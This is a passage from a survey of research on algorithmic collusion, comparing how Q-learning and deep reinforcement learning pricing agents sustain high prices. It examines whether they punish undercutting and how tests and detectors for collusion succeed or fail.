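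Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises set off price wars. They also found learners that settled on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and penalised departures from them. It seems that price wars can follow departures from whatever a pair is used to, even when the firms would be better off leaving it.

In their 2023 note *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano and colleagues reply that algorithms that punish price rises are still genuinely colluding, because a trigger strategy can punish any departure from the usual price. But they find it puzzling that algorithms learn to punish rises by trial and error. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a trigger strategy that punishes rises is possible in theory.

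### Two policies that always return

What these tests can establish is easier to see in a game with only two actions. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained Q-learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With one round of memory, a policy has only four entries, so an examiner can read it directly. The policies that the algorithms often learned included Pavlov and one that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift.

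| What happened last round | Pavlov | Win-shift, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Defect |
| Only one cooperated | Defect | Defect |
| Both defected | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Two Pavlov players cooperate in every round, while two win-shift, lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each pair has a single attractor and returns to it from every starting point.

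However, only Pavlov deters defection. In one of Kasberger and colleagues' games, a player earns 48 when both cooperate, 25 when both defect, and 50 for defecting against a cooperator. A player who defects against Pavlov gains 2 and then loses 23 in the next round. Defecting against win-shift, lose-shift in a cooperative round also gains 2 but loses nothing afterwards, because both players would have defected in the next round anyway.

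A single attractor is therefore compatible with or without a real threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's finding weakens the case for punishment because it offers another explanation for the recovery, but it does not rule punishment out. Settling the question requires checking whether deviating is profitable.

A policy like Pavlov could also work in Calvano and colleagues' market. When both firms charge the monopoly price, the best one-round undercut gains 0.074 in profit. A single round at the Nash price afterwards would cost the undercutter 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting, which is enough to deter the undercut. In Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners in a simplified pricing market learned Pavlov.

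### Does any deviation pay?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated Calvano and colleagues' calculation. A firm that undercut for one round and then returned to its learned policy gained 0.035 on average in that round and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. The undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent.

But a firm that wants to exploit its rival doesn't have to return to its old policy after one price cut. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues had shown that policies which are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same price wars. They argued that a proper test would have to consider every possible deviation, and they ran such a test for a market with two prices. A firm with one round of memory has only 16 possible policies when there are two prices, but 15²²⁵ when there are 15, which is far too many to list.

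Dynamic programming finds the best policy without listing every possible one. It starts with a guess at the value of each of the 225 states. For each state, it then finds the price that gives the highest sum of current profit and the discounted value of the next state, and this sum becomes the new guess. It repeats this step until the guesses stop changing. The chosen prices then form the most profitable policy against that rival, given all the ways the rival reacts.

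The best policy raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and by up to 93.7 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already playing a best response, and both firms were doing so in only one pair. If both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.322, and a 17.5 per cent gain would raise that to 0.378. The best reply to a price of 1.78 earns only 0.354, which suggests that the deviating firm sometimes draws its rival into charging more than 1.78.

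This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that firms lost only 0.2 per cent of their profit on average by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret this figure as the gain from changing one price, starting from the usual prices, and then following the learned policy. If their interpretation is correct, both results can hold. A rival might punish one price cut harshly but respond to a particular second cut with a very high price, so that making both cuts is profitable even though making only the first is not.

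Exploration may explain why firms would learn to deter one kind of deviation but not the other. Late in training, an exploring firm usually makes one random price change and then returns to its preferred prices, which is the deviation that Calvano and colleagues tested. A firm that explores with a probability of 2 per cent does so twice in a row about once in 2,500 rounds. There are 225 possible two-price sequences, so any particular one comes up about once in 560,000 rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso likewise argue that, as exploration fades, the firms visit fewer and fewer states, and the table entries for the other states keep their initial values or reflect a handful of visits.

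Training length also affects the result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed number of rounds and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When they retrained five pairs without restarts until the policies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 per cent. The one-round undercut was unprofitable in all five pairs. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but unfinished learning probably explains part of the 17.5 per cent.

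Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the learners don't try the profitable deviations. That is convincing for frozen Q-learners. But the price war does deter the simplest form of undercutting, so their description of the deterrence as incomplete fits their numbers better than their title's claim that there is none.

### Punishment rules written by hand

One possible explanation for the missing threats is that a table with 225 states cannot store a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ruled this out by writing two such rules into tables of the same size:

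- The reactive policy charges a cooperative price unless the rival's last price was below a threshold, in which case it charges the Nash price.
- The grim policy does the same, but it also keeps charging the Nash price once its own last price was the Nash price. Its own price therefore records that the punishment has begun.

In the test, the reactive and grim policies each faced a scripted rival that undercut for five rounds and then returned to the cooperative price. The reactive policy punished the rival for five rounds and then resumed cooperation, while the grim policy never resumed it.

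In a grid with each firm's last price on its own axis, the hand-built tables form clean bands because the policy gives the same reply to every price below the threshold. The learned tables look random except at the prices the firms usually charge. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also held each firm's own last price at its usual level and recorded its reply to every possible price of its rival. A firm maximising current profit would charge more when its rival charged more. The learned replies had an average rank correlation of only 0.18 with this pattern, with individual firms ranging from −0.70 to 0.84.

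An irregular table can still deter undercutting if the replies to the tempting price cuts are harsh enough. The two hand-built rules are also not the most natural comparison, because two firms using either rule would not return to high prices after a one-round cut, as the trained firms do. Two reactive policies would take turns charging the Nash price forever, as two tit-for-tat players do, and two grim policies would both stay at the Nash price. A hand-built version of Pavlov would return to high prices, and its table would still be regular. The comparison shows that a detector looking for clean thresholds might recognise a rule that a person wrote and miss a learned one.

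Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired the trained firms with a scripted opponent that permanently punishes undercutting. They started each match at a cooperative price, since the opponent would otherwise have begun punishing at once. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 firms (77 per cent) had undercut the opponent and triggered the punishment. Across nine scripted opponents, the collusion index averaged 0.155, ranging from 0.12 against an opponent that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

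These results show that the trained firms do not recognise a threat from an unfamiliar opponent, but they might still make threats themselves. Frozen firms also cannot learn from the punishment they receive. If the cooperative starting price was higher than a firm's usual price, some of the undercuts may just have been moves back towards it.

### New partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also re-matched the frozen firms into 2,000 random pairs from different training runs. The average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, a much larger proportional drop than Lanctot and colleagues measured on their smallest laser-tag map. In 7.4 per cent of the new pairs, prices were below the Nash level.

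The index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the firms came from pairs that had settled on the same price. If both firms in both runs had always charged 1.78, a firm from one run paired with a firm from the other would keep charging 1.78 if they started there. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 starting points, and from most of these the new partners evidently did not reach the shared price.

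As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had found much the same in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). In their version of the market, which had 20 possible prices, firms matched with new partners went back to Nash prices on average. The three economists attributed this to overfitting to the training partner. When they let each firm see only its own last price, collusion survived the change of partner.

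That exception is surprising, because a firm that cannot see its rival's price cannot retaliate when the rival cuts it. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) describes how such firms can still keep prices high through self-punishment. After a firm cuts its price, its learned policy can keep charging low prices for a while, so the cut costs the firm money even if the rival does nothing. A detector that checks only whether an algorithm uses its rivals' prices would miss self-punishment.

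The original pairs may still have used punishment, even though prices collapsed after re-matching. Two firms that each punish any departure from their usual prices would also start a price war if those usual prices differed. The collapse does show that the high prices depend on a particular pairing, so changing partners would disrupt them, at least for a time.

How long the disruption lasts depends on whether the firms keep learning, as Calvano and colleagues' re-matched firms did. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) estimates that collusion takes roughly 40,000 rounds to re-emerge, which would be about 14 months if sellers changed their prices every 15 minutes.

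Q-learners learn different strategies when they change partners during training. Kasberger and colleagues trained groups of ten Q-learners and re-matched them at random after each repeated game. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except where future rewards carried a lot of weight and the reward for mutual cooperation was high. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on the grim trigger strategy, which the algorithms had hardly ever learned with a fixed partner. The groups of ten also trained for longer, so changing partners may not be the only cause. But the result suggests that Q-learners can learn explicit threats when they can't rely on one partner's habits during training.

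### Genuine and spurious collusion

In the 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues call collusion spurious when firms keep prices high only because they have missed a chance to earn more. They studied it in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. Firms without memory almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07, when they explored at random. But prices stayed well above cost when these firms explored only because their tables started with very high values.

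The same difference appeared when the firms could remember the last round. With random exploration, prices were competitive at low discount factors, and at high ones the firms earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit. With high starting values, prices were high even at discount factors close to zero, where future punishment hardly matters. Forced price cuts provoked retaliation after random exploration, but not when high starting values had produced high prices in firms that had no memory or had discount factors near zero.

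The effect of the discount factor is the best evidence for genuine collusion. Randomly exploring firms reach high prices only if they care about the future, which would be hard to explain if those prices lasted only because nobody tested them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only a discount factor of 0.95, so their results do not show whether the best deviation becomes more profitable as the discount factor falls.

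Banchio and Mantegazza (discussed in Calvano and colleagues' note and by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso) show how learners can cooperate without any threat. Their algorithms play the prisoner's dilemma without memory and so should learn to defect, but they can instead alternate between cooperation and defection because the estimated values of the two actions stay almost equal. This happens because each algorithm updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, and the estimate for defecting changes faster than the one for cooperating. With enough random exploration, the algorithms learn to defect.

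Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that something similar may sustain collusion between their pricing firms, even though these firms have memory and could have learned to punish. They support this with an experiment that made the price grid finer but kept training at two million rounds. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. A finer grid has more states, so the firms have less experience of each one.

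However, the firms in this experiment may have had too little training. Two million rounds update each table entry almost 600 times on average with 15 prices, but only twice with 100. Calvano and colleagues trained until the policies settled and still found a profit gain of 70 per cent with 100 prices. By comparison, an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of only about 37 per cent if both firms charge the same price.

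Kasberger and colleagues' results support the view that exploration makes learned collusion more genuine, at least where the rewards for cooperation are high. As they increased exploration, Pavlov, which deters defection, became the most common policy. Win-shift, lose-shift doesn't deter defection, and it eventually became rarer.

### Choosing a policy before entering the market

A firm that buys a pricing algorithm can choose which trained policy to use and how fast it should adapt. Luo and colleagues asked whether firms choosing in their own interest would still collude. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners using Calvano and colleagues' method, then sorted the 1,000 policies by how much each earned with its training partner and against a rival playing a best response to it. One group earned little with its partners, another earned a lot with them but could be exploited, and a "robustly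 colluding" group did well in both tests.

Each firm then chose a group and a learning rate, and the two firms played 10,000 rounds, equivalent to about three months of price changes at 15-minute intervals. Luo and colleagues never paired a policy with its training partner. They simulated every combination of choices and entered the average profits in a payoff table. This table defines a meta-game, in which each firm's move is its choice of group and learning rate. In an equilibrium of the meta-game, neither firm can gain by switching to a different group or learning rate.

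When both firms had a cost of 1, in one equilibrium both chose exploitable policies that adapted quickly and reached a profit gain of about 70 per cent. In another, where the firms mixed several choices, the gain was about 50 per cent. The quick adapters averaged a profit of 0.28 a round over the whole period, only about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels, presumably because the average includes the time they spent adapting. Collusion still returned much sooner than the 40,000 rounds in the earlier studies would suggest.

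Collusion was weaker when Luo and colleagues lowered both firms' costs to 0.8. It did not last when only one firm had the lower cost, because that firm did best by choosing a competitive policy and undercutting its rival. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits despite unequal costs, but their firms always trained together and used the same settings.

Some of Luo and colleagues' policies kept prices high even against a rival playing a best response, so they deterred undercutting more than Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's averages would suggest. In a version with four possible prices, these policies formed a distinct cluster. With 15 prices, they were the top third of a continuous range, so "robust" there means only more robust than the other policies. Luo and colleagues also found no evidence of credible threats, which are punishments that it would be in a firm's own interest to carry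 out. A rival's frozen policy can still deter a firm from undercutting, even if the rival would do better not to retaliate.

### How people do it

Kasberger and colleagues compared their algorithms with people playing the same prisoner's dilemma games. They used earlier laboratory data and ran new experiments with 240 participants. The table gives cooperation rates for three of the twelve games. The algorithms in it trained with a fixed partner.

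| Reward for mutual cooperation, discount factor | People | Algorithms, usual exploration | Algorithms, 50 times more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 0.75 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 48, 0.90 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 48, 0.95 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

When the algorithms explored the usual amount, people cooperated more than they did in all twelve games, although the difference was not always statistically significant. When the algorithms explored much more, they cooperated more than people only in games where future payoffs counted heavily and the payoff from cooperation was high.

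People also used different strategies from the algorithms. In the four games most favourable to cooperation, the grim trigger and tit-for-tat families accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of people's play, and people did not use Pavlov or win-shift, lose-shift. The algorithms that trained with a fixed partner usually went back to cooperating without waiting for the other player to do so. An investigator who looks only for punishments like people's, which last until the other player cooperates again or for ever, might therefore miss how these algorithms retaliate.

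The comparison may not carry over to real markets, where firms can choose among many prices. As Kasberger and colleagues note, Werner found algorithms can be more collusive than people in a market experiment. When the two competed in the same market, Werner's results varied widely because people used very different strategies against the algorithms.

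## Deep reinforcement learning price setters: speed, strategies and failures

Deep networks can reach high prices much sooner than Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, which took hundreds of thousands of rounds, but studies disagree about how fast these networks learn and what prices they reach. The same algorithm reached near-monopoly prices in one study and competitive prices in another. Some of the highest prices came from sellers that do not punish undercutting.

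### From a table to a network

Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replaced the Q-table with a small deep Q-network. The network takes the two firms' last prices as inputs, has two hidden layers of 32 units, and outputs an estimated value for each of the 15 possible prices. It has 1,647 weights, about half the number of entries in the table. Adding a third firm makes the table 15 times as large but adds only 32 weights to the network.

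All the estimates depend on the same weights, so experience carries over to nearby prices, but correcting one estimate can make others worse. Because the network cannot represent every possible policy, there is usually no single policy within its reach that is best from every state, and "maximise discounted profit" no longer picks out one answer. Hettich and Frick therefore train their agents to maximise average profit per round. The target for each update changes from r + γ max Q(s′, a′) to

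r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′),

where r̄ is a running estimate of the average profit. Frick adds that discounting makes little economic sense over such short rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per half-hour, profit a year away would be worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of its present value.

Frick uses soft actor-critic, which also works without a list of possible prices. The actor network turns last round's prices into the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the firm draws its next price from that curve, so exploration is part of the policy. An ε-greedy Q-learner experiments equally often in every state. But soft actor-critic only has to keep its randomness near a target on average across states, so it can learn to price almost predictably in states it knows well and experiment more in others.

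Even a fast learner cannot learn to collude until its rival becomes predictable. A rival that prices at random does not punish price cuts, so the best reply is to price competitively. Hettich's and Frick's agents both cut their prices at first and raised them only later.

### Deep Q-networks with two to ten firms

Hettich trained pairs of deep Q-networks in Calvano and colleagues' market, in 50 runs of 100,000 rounds each. Profits began to rise after about 20,000 rounds, when the probability of choosing a price at random had fallen to roughly 19 per cent. Over the last 5,000 rounds the average profit gain was 63 per cent, close to the 67 per cent that Hettich's own Q-learners reached in a million rounds. Those 20,000 rounds would take four weeks if sellers changed their prices 30 times an hour, the most that Amazon's interface allowed, and nearly 14 months if they changed them every half-hour.

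Hettich then froze the policies and forced one firm to charge the Nash price for a round. In the next round, the rival cut its price and the first firm kept its price low, apparently expecting the cut. Prices were close to their old level within five rounds. On average, the learned policy responded in the same way whichever firm had cut its price, and it raised prices again once both were low. Hettich compares this policy to the Pavlov strategy.

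These results depend on the size of the replay buffer, the store of past rounds from which the network learns. With a small buffer, the training data changed too quickly for the firms to learn each other's strategies, and they stayed near the Nash price. Hettich tested a range of sizes and chose 5,000 rounds, where profit gains were similar to those of Q-learning. The 63 per cent figure therefore applies to a suitably tuned network and would not hold for every deep Q-network.

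Collusion weakened quickly as the number of firms grew. The profit gain was 30 per cent with three firms and below 20 per cent with more, and it had disappeared by seven firms at the latest. Larger networks and five times as much training made little difference. But when Hettich let the firms observe the average, lowest and highest price of the last round instead of the list of individual prices, the profit gain rose to 57 per cent with three firms, 36 per cent with four and 27 per cent with five. The lowest price shows at once whether any firm has undercut the others, so the designer gave the firms the information they needed to punish undercutting without programming the punishment itself.

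An additional firm in a market is not necessarily a learner. When Hettich added a third firm that copied the lowest price of the previous round, the two networks still achieved a profit gain of 73 per cent. The third firm followed a fixed rule, so it did not make the market less predictable.

A faster learner may exploit a slower one instead of colluding with it. Hettich paired a deep Q-network (DQN) with an ordinary Q-learner for 100,000 rounds. The network undercut its slower rival and earned more than the monopoly profit, while the Q-learner earned about the Nash profit. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DQN and PPO agents facing a pretrained Q-learner also settled on low prices and earned more than the Q-learner.

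A detector based only on the two firms' average profit could misclassify this as collusion. When one firm makes the best one-round undercut against a rival that stays at the monopoly price, their average profit corresponds to a profit gain of about 73 per cent, although the rival earns less than it would under competition. The mismatched pair did learn to collude when Hettich extended training to a million rounds.

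### A market with a last day

Airlines compete for passengers on a flight only until it departs, and each has a fixed number of seats. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated such a market with two sellers. Each seller has 8,800 seats to sell in each 20-round episode. The agents see the round number and both sellers' last prices and remaining seats.

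The limited stock raises the competitive price. A seller gains less from undercutting if it has no seats for the extra customers, so the Nash price is 1.693 instead of 1.471, while the monopoly price remains 1.925. An investigator who ignored the stock limit would conclude that ordinary competitive prices in this market were almost halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

In theory, the sellers should compete throughout the episode. Both undercut in round 20 because there is no later round in which to punish a price cut. Since they will do so whatever happens in round 19, a cut in round 19 also goes unpunished, and both undercut there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. It does not apply to Calvano and colleagues' market, where there is always another round.

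Learning agents do not work through this argument in advance, so they would have to discover it one round at a time. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, once both firms defect in round 20, a firm that also defects in round 19 earns 5 instead of 3 and loses nothing afterwards. The firms can learn this only by trying it, and they must learn to defect in round 19 before they can gain in the same way from defecting in round 18. They also explore less over time, and Friedrich and colleagues argue that random exploration is unlikely to lead them to defect in every round back to the first.

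They trained 100 pairs of deep Q-networks for 50,000 episodes and 100 pairs of PPO agents for 1,000 episodes. Both kinds learned to compete first and then raised their prices together. To measure the result, Friedrich and colleagues combined the two sellers' profit gains, Δ₁ and Δ₂, in the formula

((√Δ₁ + √Δ₂) / 2)²,

which gives a lower score when one seller takes most of the gain. Gains of 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.1, for example, while gains of 0 and 0.2 give only 0.05. The deep Q-networks scored 0.23 on average and the PPO agents 0.43.

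Within an episode, the deep Q-network agents started with fairly low prices, raised them together and then undercut each other near the end. This matches backward induction in the final rounds but not in the earlier ones. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the gradual rise works as a signal between the agents. When they removed the stock limit, the agents colluded more strongly and charged high prices from the first round, but still undercut each other near the end.

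Forced price cuts in rounds 1 and 9 provoked only a small reaction, and prices soon recovered. Over the whole episode, the seller that cut its price broke even, while its rival lost about 0.2 per cent of its profit. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that rewards and punishments sustain the collusion. But the reaction only just cancelled the gain from cutting, so a longer or better-timed cut might be profitable.

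The PPO agents instead reached higher prices by starting each episode at a high price and slowly undercutting each other. They did not seem to punish deviations strongly. A price cut near the end of an episode could therefore be part of a routine decline under PPO but the start of a learned defection under the other algorithm.

Longer episodes led to more collusion, as one would expect if punishment needs time to work. Hiding the round number slightly lowered the collusion score, from 0.23 to 0.19 for the deep Q-networks and from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO. Theory predicts a rise, because backward induction, which undermines collusion, requires the sellers to know when the market ends. The agents could still roughly judge how close the end was from the remaining stock, so this is an imperfect test. The drop may mean that they used the round number to coordinate their prices.

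As in Hettich's experiments, the training data made a large difference. PPO usually learns from several episodes played in parallel. When Friedrich and colleagues used a very large number of them, the agents competed throughout. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the episodes, which they say made it hard for each agent to recognise and adapt to its opponent's underlying policy.

### Soft actor-critic: weak collusion, partly enforced

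Frick ran 100 pairs of soft actor-critic agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 50,000 rounds, equivalent to about six years of hourly price changes. The profit gains ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, with a mean of about 30 per cent. Prices chosen uniformly at random would have given about 40 per cent, so the average profit alone is no evidence that the agents had learned to collude.

To test for punishment, Frick froze the policies, switched off their randomness and forced one firm to make the most profitable one-round response to its rival's price. In 36 per cent of these tests, the deviation was unprofitable. In those cases, the rival cut its price for one round, and both firms then raised their prices gradually, each matching the other. When Frick repeated the same price cut for five rounds, 83 per cent of these deviations remained unprofitable. These checks are narrower than Lopes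 de Moraes and De Losso's, which allowed the deviating firm to choose the best price after every possible pair of prices.

The profitable deviations usually gained only hundredths of a per cent or less. These small gains are not evidence that the punishment almost worked, because they would have been small without any punishment. If both firms charge the same price, a profit gain of 30 per cent corresponds to a price of about 1.56. The best undercut from that price earns 0.9 per cent more for one round. Averaged over the 100 rounds that Frick measured, this is about 0.01 per cent, even if the rival never reacts.

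The share of unprofitable deviations is also hard to interpret on its own. It was 41 per cent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the Nash level, then 29 per cent after 30,000 rounds and 36 per cent after 50,000. A pair that charges the Nash price can pass the test of making deviations unprofitable without having learned to punish. Passing is therefore evidence of collusion only if prices are also high. Frick found a weak correlation of 0.20 between the two.

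In one pair of firms that Frick examined in detail, prices could settle at either of two levels. After a small price cut, they climbed back to the higher level, but after a large cut they settled near the Nash price. An examiner who tested only one size of cut would therefore think that these firms either forgave quickly or punished forever, depending on the size.

With three firms, the mean profit gain fell to about 25 per cent and the share of unprofitable deviations fell to 30 per cent. With four firms, punishment made a sizeable share of deviations unprofitable only after about 100,000 rounds.

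### High prices whatever the rival does

PPO behaved quite differently in the same market. Frick reports in a footnote that PPO's profit gain passed 80 per cent in about 5,000 rounds, a tenth of the soft actor-critic agents' training time. But the PPO agents did not reward or punish each other. They charged a high price whatever the rival had charged before.

A profit gain of 80 per cent corresponds to a price of about 1.74. If a firm's rival kept to that price whatever the firm did, the firm could cut its own price to 1.59 and earn about 8 per cent more in every round. High prices without any threat of retaliation are the naive collusion that Chica and colleagues describe, and they can last only as long as neither firm learns to undercut.

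Frick expected PPO to generalise poorly because it is on-policy, meaning it learns from rounds played by its current policy and then discards them. Deep Q-networks and soft actor-critic keep a store of older rounds, including many with low prices. If two PPO agents settle on high prices early, they have little recent experience of what happens after a price cut, so they have little opportunity to learn to punish one. This explains the lack of punishment, but not why the agents fail to learn that a slightly lower price earns more. Explaining that failure would take a full experiment with PPO rather than a footnote.

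If one agent were forced to cut its price, its rival would retaliate in Frick's successful soft actor-critic pairs but not in the PPO pairs. A detector that tests only for retaliation would therefore flag the soft actor-critic pairs and clear the PPO pairs, although the PPO pairs cost customers more. Assuming both firms in a pair charge the same price, the PPO price is about 0.27 above the Nash price, compared with 0.09 for the average soft actor-critic pair.

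An examiner who knows the demand formula has another way to detect unconditional high pricing. The most profitable reply to a rival's price of 1.74 is 1.59, so a firm that stays at 1.74 either has a reason not to undercut or has failed to learn to do so. The forced price cut then helps show which explanation is right.

### Sellers that cannot see their rivals

In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) tested whether hiding rivals' prices from deep learners prevents collusion. They trained groups of three or five sellers with DQN or PPO. In one version of the market, all customers buy from the cheapest seller. In another, cheaper sellers attract more customers, but not all of them, and a third mixes the two. The competitive price is 1.01 and the monopoly price is 1.50.

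When the sellers could see all prices, prices were above the competitive level in every setting and, on average, above the monopoly price. PPO was more profitable than DQN, and prices were no lower with five sellers than with three, unlike in Hettich's markets. Prices rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern, which Schlechtinger and colleagues interpret as the sellers taking turns. For example, when everyone buys from the cheapest seller, one seller can charge about 1.50 and earn the whole monopoly profit while the other two charge 2 or more and sell nothing.

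The same pattern appeared when rivals' prices were hidden, with slightly lower profit gains. Schlechtinger and colleagues suggest that agents can learn about their rivals through their own profits. That is possible during training, but a frozen policy whose only inputs are the seller's own last price and cost cannot respond to a rival's price cut.

The way sellers adjust their prices may explain the pattern more simply. In each round, a seller chooses one of seven steps (−2, −0.14, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.14 or 2), and the paper gives its new price as

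new price = ln(1 + exp(old price + step)).

In this formula, a step of 0 raises a price of 1.01 to 1.32 and a price of 1.50 to 1.70, when it should leave both unchanged. Even the step of −0.14 raises any price below about 2.03. Only the step of −2 lowers such a price, and it takes 1.50 down to 0.47, less than half the unit cost.

If the program used the formula as printed, no seller could charge either the competitive price or the monopoly price for two rounds in a row. Sellers would have to let their prices climb and then cut them sharply, whether or not they were coordinating or could see each other. A sawtooth pattern in this market is therefore poor evidence of collusion, though sellers might still have learned to time their cuts to suit one another. Schlechtinger and colleagues also report high prices with larger sets of steps, some of which may have allowed steady prices, so the formula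 may not be the whole explanation.

### Learners that stay near the competitive price

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO was the least collusive of the algorithms they compared. They trained each algorithm against a copy of itself in 50 runs, with 200,000 rounds for the deep learners and two million for Q-learning. They counted a run as dispersed if the two firms' prices differed by more than a fifth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. They called the other runs competitive if the collusion index was below 0.05 and collusive if it was higher. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the results were:

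| Algorithm | Competitive | Collusive | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| DQN | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| PPO, 15 prices | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| PPO, continuous prices | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic | 12% | 80% | 8% |

With continuous prices, PPO's average collusion index was only 0.004. Deng and colleagues argue that PPO's random policy helps it explore more effectively, so it is less likely to get stuck at high prices.

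This is hard to reconcile with Frick's PPO agents, which priced high in the same market. Deng and colleagues trained for forty times as many rounds as Frick's agents needed to reach high profits, and prices that are high after 5,000 rounds could fall later. How researchers choose settings may also matter. Deng and colleagues selected learning rates and discount factors by how quickly an algorithm reached the Nash price against a rival that always charged it, which favours algorithms that compete readily. Hettich instead kept settings that produced profit gains similar to those of Q-learning. In Friedrich and colleagues' market, PPO colluded more than DQN. Across these studies, the choice of algorithm is evidently a poor predictor of whether prices end up high.

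Deng and colleagues also studied a market in which firms have limited capacity, and classified between 94 and 100 per cent of runs as collusive for every algorithm. But they appear to have used the wrong competitive benchmark. Demand at price p is 1 − p, each firm can supply at most 0.6 units at no cost, and they take the Nash price to be 0. A price of 0 is not a Nash price, because if one firm charges 0 and sells its 0.6 units, the other can charge 0.2, sell 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2 units and earn 0.04, whereas it would earn nothing by charging 0.

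A firm that charges 0.2 earns at least 0.04 whatever its rival does, so it can earn 32 per cent of its monopoly profit of 0.125 without colluding. Some of the runs that Deng and colleagues call collusive may therefore show only competition between firms with limited capacity. Friedrich and colleagues avoided this problem by recalculating the Nash price for their stock limit.

In *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2025), agents bid for public contracts, which go to the lowest bidder. Each agent can make a fair bid, b, or one that is 30 per cent higher. Two equal bidders face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns b/2 on average if both bid fairly and 0.65b if both bid high, but if only one bids high, it earns nothing and the other earns b.

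Sadoune and colleagues trained a variant of DQN, a multi-agent version of PPO and three kinds of bandit learner for 100 auctions, repeating each experiment 100 times. The table shows the final outcomes for the two deep learners and the UCB bandit. The last column gives the square of each learner's overall share of high bids, which is how often two such bidders would both bid high if they chose independently.

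| Learner | Both fair | Both high | Different bids | Both high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN variant | 37% | 16% | 47% | 16% |
| Multi-agent PPO | 52% | 10% | 38% | 8% |
| UCB bandit | 40% | 58% | 2% | 35% |

The deep learners bid high together about as often as chance would predict, so these averages show little sign of coordination. The UCB bandits bid high together far more often, even though they have no information about previous bids and cannot punish. They almost always made identical bids, much as Hansen and colleagues' pricing bandits tried the same prices at the same time. With five bidders, all the deep learners bid high together in only 1 or 2 per cent of auctions.

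Sadoune and colleagues conclude that awarding contracts to the lowest bidder is generally resistant to tacit coordination, but 100 auctions are very few. Hettich's agents began to raise their prices only after 20,000 rounds, and even Frick's PPO agents needed about 5,000 to reach high profits. The experiment shows that the deep learners did not collude quickly, but showing that they do not collude at all would require much longer training.

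### Outcomes and strategies by algorithm

Percentages in the outcome column are average profit gains unless the table says otherwise.

| Algorithm and study | Outcome | Type of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, two firms (Hettich) | 63% | Short price war after a cut, then a return to high prices |
| DQN, seven or more firms (Hettich) | About 0% | Competitive pricing |
| DQN, 20 rounds and limited stock (Friedrich and colleagues) | Score of 0.23 | Prices rise together, with weak punishment and defection near the end |
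| PPO, 20 rounds and limited stock (Friedrich and colleagues) | Score of 0.43 | High start and gradual undercutting, with little punishment |
| Soft actor-critic (Frick) | About 30% | Punishment makes undercutting unprofitable in some runs; 36% of tested deviations did not pay |
| PPO (Frick) | Above 80% | Unconditional high pricing |
| DQN and PPO, three or five sellers (Schlechtinger and colleagues) | Above 70% | Sawtooth prices, possibly a product of the price formula |
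| PPO, continuous prices (Deng and colleagues) | 76% of runs competitive | Mostly competitive pricing |
| Soft actor-critic (Deng and colleagues) | 80% of runs collusive | High prices, with no evidence on punishment |
| DQN variant and multi-agent PPO, two bidders (Sadoune and colleagues) | Both bid high in 16% and 10% of auctions | Little or no coordination after 100 auctions |

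## Tests for collusion by pricing algorithms

Some tests for collusion by pricing algorithms need only market prices, while others need one firm's records, the algorithm itself or the policies that competing algorithms have learned. The tests also differ in which kinds of high pricing they detect.

### Market data: German petrol stations

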